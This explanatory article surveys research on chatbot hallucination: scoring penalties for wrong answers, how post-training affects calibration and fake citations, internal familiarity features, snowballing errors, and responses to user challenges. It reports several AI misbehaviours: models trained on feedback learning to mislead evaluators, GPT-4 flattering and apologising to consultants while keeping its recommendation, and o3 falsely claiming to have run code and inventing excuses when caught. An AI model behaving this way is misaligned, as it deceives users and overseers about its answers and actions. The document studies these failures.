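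Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions, as some human exams do. They call this an explicit confidence target in the preprint and an **open rubric** in the *Nature* article. A single model can then adapt to whatever penalty is stated. A secret penalty favors cautious models when it is high and bold ones when it is low, so the ranking depends on a number that the test's designers picked. Kalai and colleagues also want the mainstream tests to adopt stated penalties, because a few separate tests of hallucination have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing.

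For the *Nature* article, the researchers tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions that accompany their code, each model answered all of SimpleQA five times, once with only the question and once for each of the penalties 0, 1, 3 and 9 with the scoring rule in the prompt. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers also tried to reduce guessing by asking the model twice and replacing its answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed.

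The scoring rule determines whether this consistency check looks like an improvement. Suppose it removes 100 answers, of which 30 were right. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model loses 30 points. With a penalty of $L = 3$, it loses 30 points but avoids losing $70 \times 3 = 210$, for a net gain of 180. In general, the check raises the score if the share of right answers among those it removes is below $L/(1+L)$, the same threshold as for a single guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, the check can never raise the score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

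The check would probably have caught DeepSeek's three birthdays, but it can't catch a wrong answer that a model gives every time. When Wei and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA in 2024, even answers that a model gave frequently were correct less often than their frequency implied, according to The Decoder.

An open rubric also depends on the model's knowledge of its own limits. Imagine a model that is 98% sure of all its answers but right about only 82% of them, roughly the averages for GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit described earlier. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only above 90%, so it would answer everything and lose

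$$0.18 \times 9 - 0.82 = 0.8$$

points per question. Telling such a model about the penalty wouldn't help until someone had improved its calibration.

Some evidence suggests that instructions alone are not enough. Kalai's birthday question included an instruction to answer only if the model knew the answer. AA-Omniscience has a similar instruction to answer only when confident, but GPT-5 still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Neither prompt stated the size of a penalty, so these aren't direct tests of an open rubric.

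The *Nature* experiment compares prompts and scoring rules for models that were already trained, so it can show that a penalty favours methods that reduce guessing, but not that models would stop guessing if developers trained them on such scores. Small training experiments suggest that rewards do affect guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward for stated uncertainty and learned to abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of such a reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

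### What post-training does to confidence

The same incentive can damage a model's calibration. Imagine a question to which answer A is right with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%. In pretraining, a model does best by giving A a probability of 60% and B 40%, because its objective rewards accurate probabilities. In reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer, a model that chooses A with probability $x$ earns

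$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

which is highest when $x = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model to choose A every time. Its accuracy rises from 52% (which is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) to 60%, but its probability for A is now 100%, so it has become both more accurate and more overconfident.

In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but they matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. Six newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested in 2026 changed in the same way. But post-training also makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions from their training text.

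Many developers also train models on preferences, either from human raters or from a **reward model**, a program that learns to predict raters' preferences. If raters don't check facts, a confident invention can look as good as a true answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that language models used as judges make similar mistakes, favouring longer answers even when these contain errors and often marking fluent false statements as correct.

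Invented citations are a good test of guessing because they look like support for an answer and few readers check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked models 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine. The relevant work was well known for a third of the questions, real but obscure for another third, and nonexistent for the rest. The first analysis covered twelve versions of open-weight models, some only pretrained and others from later stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

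That is a very large increase, but pretrained models may have invented fewer citations partly because they offered fewer. Naboulsi's most convincing test keeps each model the same and changes only the prompt. Asking for citations increased invention much more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones, by 47.8 percentage points in the first analysis and 41.5 with three more versions included. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect, so length alone can't explain the result.

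Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counted sources without checking them would have rewarded the models that invented more. This shows how rewards could encourage invention, but the comparison involved no human raters. For evidence from human raters, Naboulsi cites a 2024 study in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to.

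One result goes against the incentive explanation. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this didn't happen. The models may have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they couldn't supply. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed them to abstain made almost no difference. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may produce fake citations, but that proving this would require changing the reward during training. Naboulsi also fairly criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating their effects in an experiment.

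### Would users accept more abstention?

The main published objection to the proposed remedy comes from Wei Xing, an assistant professor, who argues that people want confident answers to any question and would leave a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. Live Science published Xing's essay as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing adds that measuring uncertainty takes extra computing power, so companies that serve consumers have a financial reason to let models guess.

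The point about cost holds for methods like the consistency check, which needs two answers to every question. It applies less to a model that has learned to write "I don't know" in its first answer, because that reply is usually shorter than an invented one. The prediction about users is harder to judge because Xing gives no data on how they react. Abstention rates from SimpleQA would also exaggerate the problem, because its questions are harder than those most people ask a chatbot.

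In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, says that a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything is no use, and calls for rewards that help developers find a point between always guessing and never answering. Penalties for wrong answers can do this, since a developer can set a low penalty for a brainstorming tool and a high one for medical questions.

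Vempala told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences. The proposal in the *Nature* article leaves pretraining as it is and changes how developers score the finished model.

Google's recent models are evidence against the strongest version of Xing's argument, that companies won't reduce guessing while their business incentives stay the same. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience, even though it would rank below Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy alone.

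## What happens inside a model when it makes something up, and how does one error lead to more?

A model may invent a fact because it recognises a name but lacks the fact itself. In one Claude model that researchers have traced in detail, a familiar name switches off a tendency to decline to answer. Other models carry similar signals, but researchers dispute how much the models use them. Once a false statement is in the text, a model may support it with more false statements, including some that it rejects when asked separately.

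### A familiar name with a missing fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit inside a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret, so the researchers built a replacement model that imitates Claude's activity with 30 million **features**. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as Claude answered.

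One question was about Michael Batkin, a name Claude doesn't know. When Claude only had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Claude apologised and wrote that it had no definitive record of him. In the chat, features related to sport still pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

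Features active in almost any chat switched on the "can't answer" group of features, so declining seems to be Claude's default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed that group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes wrote words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

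The mechanism fails when Claude recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers. Several of the known-answer and known-person features were weakly active for Karpathy, while the known-answer features were inactive for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features while Claude answered the question about Karpathy, it eventually declined. The wrong date for the Glasgow Coma Scale in the invented conversation could arise in the same way, since the scale's name is much better known than its year.

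These experiments show that the mechanism can produce a made-up answer, but not how many made-up answers it accounts for. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects. Raising the unfamiliar-name features also didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question, which the simple account doesn't predict. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

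### Do models use the familiarity signal?

Anthropic's work followed a similar finding in open-weight models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, the smaller Gemma had one feature that was active mostly for known names and another that was active mostly for unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

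Raising the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The features also changed how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name, which could affect whether the model retrieved facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, so post-training probably reused a distinction the model had already learned.

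Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, dispute this reading. They repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names and got the same strong effect, with refusals rising from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a value near the top of its ordinary range raised refusals by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The much higher value reached in the original steering raised them by 12 points. Extreme values can set off processes that the model doesn't use when it reads ordinary text.

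Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, one common and one rare, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The model's answers were 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying all of the model's activity at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the whole difference. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. So the activity at that point contained the relevant information, but the feature carried little of it.

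Che and Li also tested broader patterns of activity that separate known from unknown names. In Llama, copying the pattern from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 89% of the usual difference in refusals, but the reverse change removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information, which would explain why removing one copy had little effect. Familiarity seems to affect refusals in these models, but not through a single switch. The same doubt applies to the experiments on Claude, which also needed very large changes.

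A model can detect that a name is unknown and still answer questions about it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the internal activity of four models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, perfectly separated fake names from real ones. Shifting that activity along the direction that separated the names barely changed the models' behaviour, and could make their inventions worse.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones, and found a similar split. Every family of models had a signal that separated the real names from the invented ones, but only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without any intervention. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers, and was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the names.

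Steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. Steering alone can't show that Gemma ordinarily uses this direction, but Brzezinka also looked at its answers without steering. Gemma refused to answer questions on seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly ones with a weak familiarity signal. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) likewise finds that models refuse less often as names become more recognisable, except for a group of models that never refuse and write a confident biography of anyone.

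Whether a model makes up an answer depends on the kind of fact as well as the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on 15 kinds of fact about made-up names. For some kinds, a simple fixed calculation turns a model's internal representation of a name into its representation of the answer. Models were more likely to invent an answer for these kinds instead of declining, probably because the calculation gives a plausible result for any name, even one the model has never seen.

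### Neurons that predict invented answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of invented answers in single neurons, the basic units of a model. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they took 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, and trained a simple classifier to tell the wrong answers from the right ones by neuron activity. The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. In Llama 3.3 70B, it correctly classified 83% of new trivia answers, compared with 68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. Guessing would have given 50%, so even random neurons carry a good deal of information about errors.

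When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, misleading documents, wrong corrections from users and harmful requests. One model, for example, described cats' feathers. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of the truth. The classifiers also worked on the pretrained versions of the models, so the pattern must begin before post-training.

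Later tests support the prediction more than the explanation. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. The poor transfer may partly reflect different kinds of error, since some subjects involved sorting financial news by sentiment or finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't an invented fact. Gao and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on trivia, did work on biomedical questions.

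Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, again found small sets of neurons that predicted errors, this time in two models with 4 billion parameters. Silencing the neurons didn't make the models more accurate. In Gemma 3 4B, it lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The test counted refusals as wrong, so some of the lost answers may have been refusals rather than made-up answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma closely tracked others that the method had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave partly different sets. The neurons are useful for predicting errors, but there is little reason to think they cause the model to make things up.

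### False reasons for a wrong answer

The mechanisms above concern a first false statement. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what follows one. They asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. The researchers use the term **snowballed hallucination** for a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about it separately.

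The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks. The first asked whether a given number was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. When a model answered wrongly, they extracted the false claim it had given to support its answer and asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

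| Task | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, false claims it rejected separately | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, false claims it rejected separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

(For ChatGPT on senators, the paper also gives a count of 98 claims out of 153. That is 64%, and would lower the average to 66%.)

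Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the order in which the models write. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. These questions take more steps to work out than a model can carry out while computing a single token, so the first word is partly a guess. That word then stays in the context, and a fluent continuation has to agree with it.

The error rates are hard to interpret because every question of a given type had the same correct answer. Every number was prime, no senator matched the criteria and no route existed, so a model that habitually answered "no" would fail all the prime questions and pass all the others. Every claim in the separate checks was false, so the same habit would look like recognizing errors. But that habit can't explain GPT-4's results on senators, because GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" to 87% of the original questions, then rejected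 74% of the claims it had made in support.

The percentages show that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They don't measure how much of the problem came from staying consistent with the first word, because the separate questions were also easier. Checking one possible factor takes less work than finding one.

### What changes when a model reasons first?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with "Let's think step by step" added to each question, so that the models would reason before answering. The average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. In 55 of GPT-4's remaining 58 errors, the reasoning still contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately. The paper reports this as a snowballing rate of 95%, which is a share of the remaining errors and so doesn't show how much they fell. Across all 1,500 questions,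 GPT-4's errors with such claims fell from 1,086 to 55.

Reasoning models now write out their working without a special prompt, but an early mistake can still affect the rest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 questions to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, turned it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered that question correctly. It may not have known all these facts reliably, because a second attempt at the same step might also have succeeded by luck. But the result suggests that something like snowballing also happens within the reasoning of current models.

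More reasoning doesn't reliably help with facts that a model has to remember. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering questions without search. In gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, longer reasoning mainly changed whether the model answered at all. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's rate of false answers rose by 25 percentage points when it reasoned more than eight times as long, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined after shorter reasoning. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers with longer reasoning, but 93% of the improvement on SimpleQA came from declining to answer rather than from finding the right answer.

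In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received an honour from an AI association. It gave up when it reasoned only a little, but with more reasoning it went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. During that longer reasoning, it referred to a CV and a web page that it couldn't open. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people.

They also report that with more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through on average instead of 46%, which is earlier only relative to the reasoning's length. If the reasoning grows from 100 tokens to 800, the wrong answer first appears around token 138 instead of token 46. The model then writes another 662 tokens instead of 54, which leaves much more room to invent support for the wrong answer.

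None of this shows that training models to reason makes them less truthful. Zhao and colleagues changed how long a given model reasoned, not its training, and they note that some reasoning can be better than none. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and developers' reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. In the 58 sources they reviewed on this question, they found no matched comparison in which a change improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable about facts.

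### Do models write more when they are unsure?

The evidence on tangents is limited. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) starts from the idea that people often say more when they are unsure, and tests whether language models do the same, a behavior it calls **verbosity compensation**. The study compares models' uncertainty in long and short answers. It also uses length as a warning sign, passing a question from weaker to stronger models until one gives a short answer.

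For open-weight models, the study measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words of its own answer. If an answer has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

This measure can hide a guess in a long answer. Suppose a model answers only "1964" and gives that token a probability of 20%, for a perplexity of 5. If the model writes the same date in a sentence with nine other tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the perplexity falls to about 1.3, although the date is just as uncertain. The comparison also can't show that uncertainty causes length, because a question may both need a longer answer and be harder to get right.

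Zhang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that tangents can support an error. Their questions needed only a yes or no, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT justified every wrong answer. Without knowing how often the models also justified right answers, we can't tell whether errors lead to more extra detail or the models explained every answer.

Length alone seems a poor explanation, because in Naboulsi's experiments asking for longer answers didn't have the same effect as asking for citations. A better way to test tangents would be to count the unrequested claims in right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions, and check how many of those claims were false.

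### Early errors in long conversations

In a long conversation, an early error has more chances to affect later answers. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on six generation tasks. The models received either a complete instruction at the start or an incomplete request from a simulated user, who supplied the details over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower in the multi-turn conversations according to the abstract, though a figure caption gives 35%. Most of the drop came from the models becoming less reliable, rather than from a decline in their best performance. The researchers conclude that models that take a wrong turn get lost and don't recover.

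This drop measures failed tasks rather than false statements, and its cause is disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what the user wants, and that a method aimed at reducing these misreadings recovers much of the lost performance. The two accounts are fairly compatible. A model that misreads an incomplete request may start with a wrong assumption, which then stays in the context as part of its first reply.

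Other studies follow false claims more directly. As the first section described, GPT-5.2 stopped repeating false facts from its own earlier replies when Huang and colleagues removed those replies. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested three models on clinical cases where some evidence was missing or arrived late. The missing or late evidence had little effect on how often the models first made unsupported claims, but it made the models more likely to keep those claims in later turns and use them in a diagnosis.

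*MM-Snowball* (2026) found a similar problem in conversations about images. A tester mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, then referred to the object as "it" in later questions and asked the model to reason about it. The models tended to give answers that matched the conversation rather than the picture. Because the tester was trying to mislead the models, the results show that an error can spread this way but don't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

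Errors can also spread from one model to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of AI agents in which each works on the previous one's output. GPT-4o's error detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, and 23.7% of the errors were never detected. An error started as a raw figure that a checker could compare with its source, but by the last stage it was part of an approved conclusion, which may no longer contain a figure to check.

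## What do chatbots do when a user says they are wrong?

When a user objects, the same chatbot can defend some wrong answers and abandon some right ones. A bare "Are you sure?" may help small models more than it hurts them if they can write out some reasoning before giving a final answer. A coherent argument for a wrong answer is more harmful and can make large models change their answers too. When a chatbot rejects a false claim, it often adds praise or agreement, so the user may not notice the rejection.

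### Two failures in one model

Researchers at the University of Arizona looked for both failures in seven models. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that cheese is green or that coffee stunts growth, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with 3 of the statements at the start and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Overall, it agreed in 12.3% of its replies, more than any other model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed least, in 0.08% of its replies, or about 4 in 5,000.

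The researchers then showed the models their own replies that had agreed with something false, and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of these errors, and Llama 3 70B corrected 96%. ChatGPT 3.5 corrected only 32%, making it one of the hardest models to correct. It was also the easiest to mislead, so agreeing with false claims and failing to retract errors can't simply be opposite ends of one scale.

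Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors. This may be a drawback of firmness, but it could also be chance. A model that corrects half of its errors would leave all four uncorrected about once in 16 tries, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the repetition with 33 messages that ran from calm disagreement to insults. ChatGPT 3.5's rate of agreement fell to 2.6%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of that rise may not be real, because DeepSeek often replied sarcastically and they couldn't always tell whether it was agreeing. All seven models are now nearly two years old or older.

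Most studies count only how often a model abandons right answers, so a model that rarely changes any answer can look good. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) steered Qwen3-4B along a direction that separated the right answers it kept from those it gave up. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same, so the steering had only made the model less likely to change its answers.

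### GPT-4 and the consultants

The best-known study of chatbot stubbornness followed Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues describe it in a working paper, "GenAI as a Power Persuader". Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's suggestions.

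When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and other information to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was making an effort and being transparent, but it kept the recommendation. When they pressed still more, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, friendliness and claims to credibility. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

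The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. GPT-4's appeals to credibility included apologising for errors while treating them as minor, showing its calculations, and blaming the user for not providing financial data. Its appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that fitted its original conclusion. Its appeals to emotion included repeating the consultants' own language, using "we" to describe the work, and telling them "You are correct in your assessment".

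Apologising without changing the answer is plainly bad behaviour, because it gives the user a false impression of having been heard. But in many of their messages, the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, and a reply with figures and a structured comparison is an appropriate response to that request. The same reply would be reasonable if the recommendation were right. To distinguish defending an error from explaining an answer, the researchers would need to ask GPT-4 the same questions about right and wrong recommendations and compare the replies.

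If the replies looked the same whether the original answer was right or wrong, "persuasion" would be a poor description of them. The consultants would still have a problem, because equally long and polished justifications wouldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The escalation is also hard to interpret. Only consultants who remained unconvinced kept objecting, so the later replies come from the most contested conversations. GPT-4's tactics may have changed because these consultants applied more pressure or because they were asking different things. Judging how resistant GPT-4 was to correction would also require knowing how often it changed a wrong recommendation.

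Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that their task has a correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. The researchers had a set answer to the case, but a business recommendation leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than a date or a sum. The objection about the model's age is fair, since the study can't show how current models behave.

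Accounts also differ on the number of participants, which Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives as 244. The 72 are probably the consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. If so, about 70% didn't try to check the answers in the chat, which may be a bigger risk than GPT-4's replies to those who did. The 4,339 prompts may cover the larger group, since they come to about 18 per person for 244 people and 60 for 72.

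### Defending actions that never happened

A model's claim about its own actions can be easier to check than a business recommendation. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the results of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model couldn't run code in these tests, but it often claimed to have done so.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying it from the program's output. It then claimed it couldn't recover the real prime because it had closed the session. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

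Retractions can be tricky to count, as the o3 example shows. The model admitted that the number was wrong, so a simple count would record a retraction. But it kept the more serious false claim, that it had tested a number at all, and made up more details to support it. GPT-4 did something similar when it apologized to the consultants, conceding a small point but keeping its conclusion.

Transluce's evidence is stronger than the consultants study's in one respect, because these replies cannot be read as fair explanations of a true answer. It is weaker on frequency, because the researchers were looking for such conversations, partly with automated testers, so their examples don't show how often an ordinary user would have one.

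### What does a bare "Are you sure?" do?

In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and three colleagues challenged the answers of ten models with questions such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%.

Lee's study shows that such results can depend on how much a model may write before it commits to an answer. Lee tested four open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model had to choose one of four letters straight away. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After the model replied, Lee took the most probable letter as its final answer.

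The main comparison limited replies to either 96 tokens (about 70 words) or 1,024 tokens. For OLMo-2 7B, the shorter limit was 256 tokens.

| Model and test | Reply limit, in tokens | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
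| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With the longer limit, the Qwen models corrected far more of their wrong answers, while their cave rates rose much less or not at all. All three Qwen gains are statistically significant. The changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance.

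Half of Qwen3-4B's replies on MMLU were longer than 396 tokens when the model had room, so a limit of 96 must have cut most replies off. A limit can greatly affect how often a model changes its answer. When Lee made OLMo-2 answer without writing anything first, it never changed its answer, right or wrong. With 1,024 tokens, the same model abandoned a fifth of its right answers on MMLU.

Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, far more than random switching would produce. A model that changed 13.6% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and chose among the other three options at random would correct only a third of the wrong answers it changed, or about 4.5% of all its wrong answers. Qwen3-4B must have been much more likely to change a wrong answer, or much better than chance at choosing the new one, and probably both.

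Lee concludes that a challenge can be useful feedback even when it gives no reason. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of having a chance to reason. The model had to give its first answer without writing out any working, while the longer limit let it write up to 1,024 tokens before its second. Qwen3-4B might have reached about the same 71.7% if the user had asked it to explain its answer, or if it had reasoned before answering the first time.

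A chatbot that reasons before answering may gain much less from being asked "Are you sure?" Lee didn't test this, because the Qwen models' thinking mode was switched off. The result still matters to researchers, because a test that cuts replies short can make a model look unable to correct itself when it only lacked the space to do so.

Confidence helps predict which right answers a model will keep. When Qwen3-4B kept one right answer after a full reply and abandoned another, it had given the one it kept a higher probability about 80% of the time. But it still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, not far below the 13.6% for all its right answers. OLMo-2 abandoned 12.8% of its most confident right answers.

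Lee also tested whether caving and correcting come from one general tendency to change answers. When Lee cut the replies short, a probe trained only on wrong answers, to separate those a model would keep from those it would correct, also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With full replies, the probe added no predictive power beyond the model's confidence. Reasoning seems to separate the two behaviours, at least in these small models.

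### When does a challenge pay?

Lee's cave and correction rates also show when a challenge raises accuracy overall. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $k$ the cave rate and $c$ the correction rate. A challenge to every answer spoils a share $ak$ of all answers and repairs a share $(1-a)c$, so accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The change is zero when $(1-a)c = ak$. Solving for $a$ gives the break-even accuracy

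$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

A challenge helps if the model's first answers are less accurate than this, and hurts if they are more accurate. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with full replies, $a = 0.66$, $c = 0.432$ and $k = 0.136$, so

$$\Delta = 0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.147 - 0.090 = 0.057$$

Out of 1,000 questions, the model answered 660 correctly at first and 340 incorrectly. When challenged, it corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 57. The break-even accuracy, the initial accuracy above which a challenge does more harm than good, is about 76%, well above the model's 66%. For OLMo-2 on ARC, the break-even accuracy was 74.2% and the initial accuracy was 76.6%, so the challenge slightly lowered its score.

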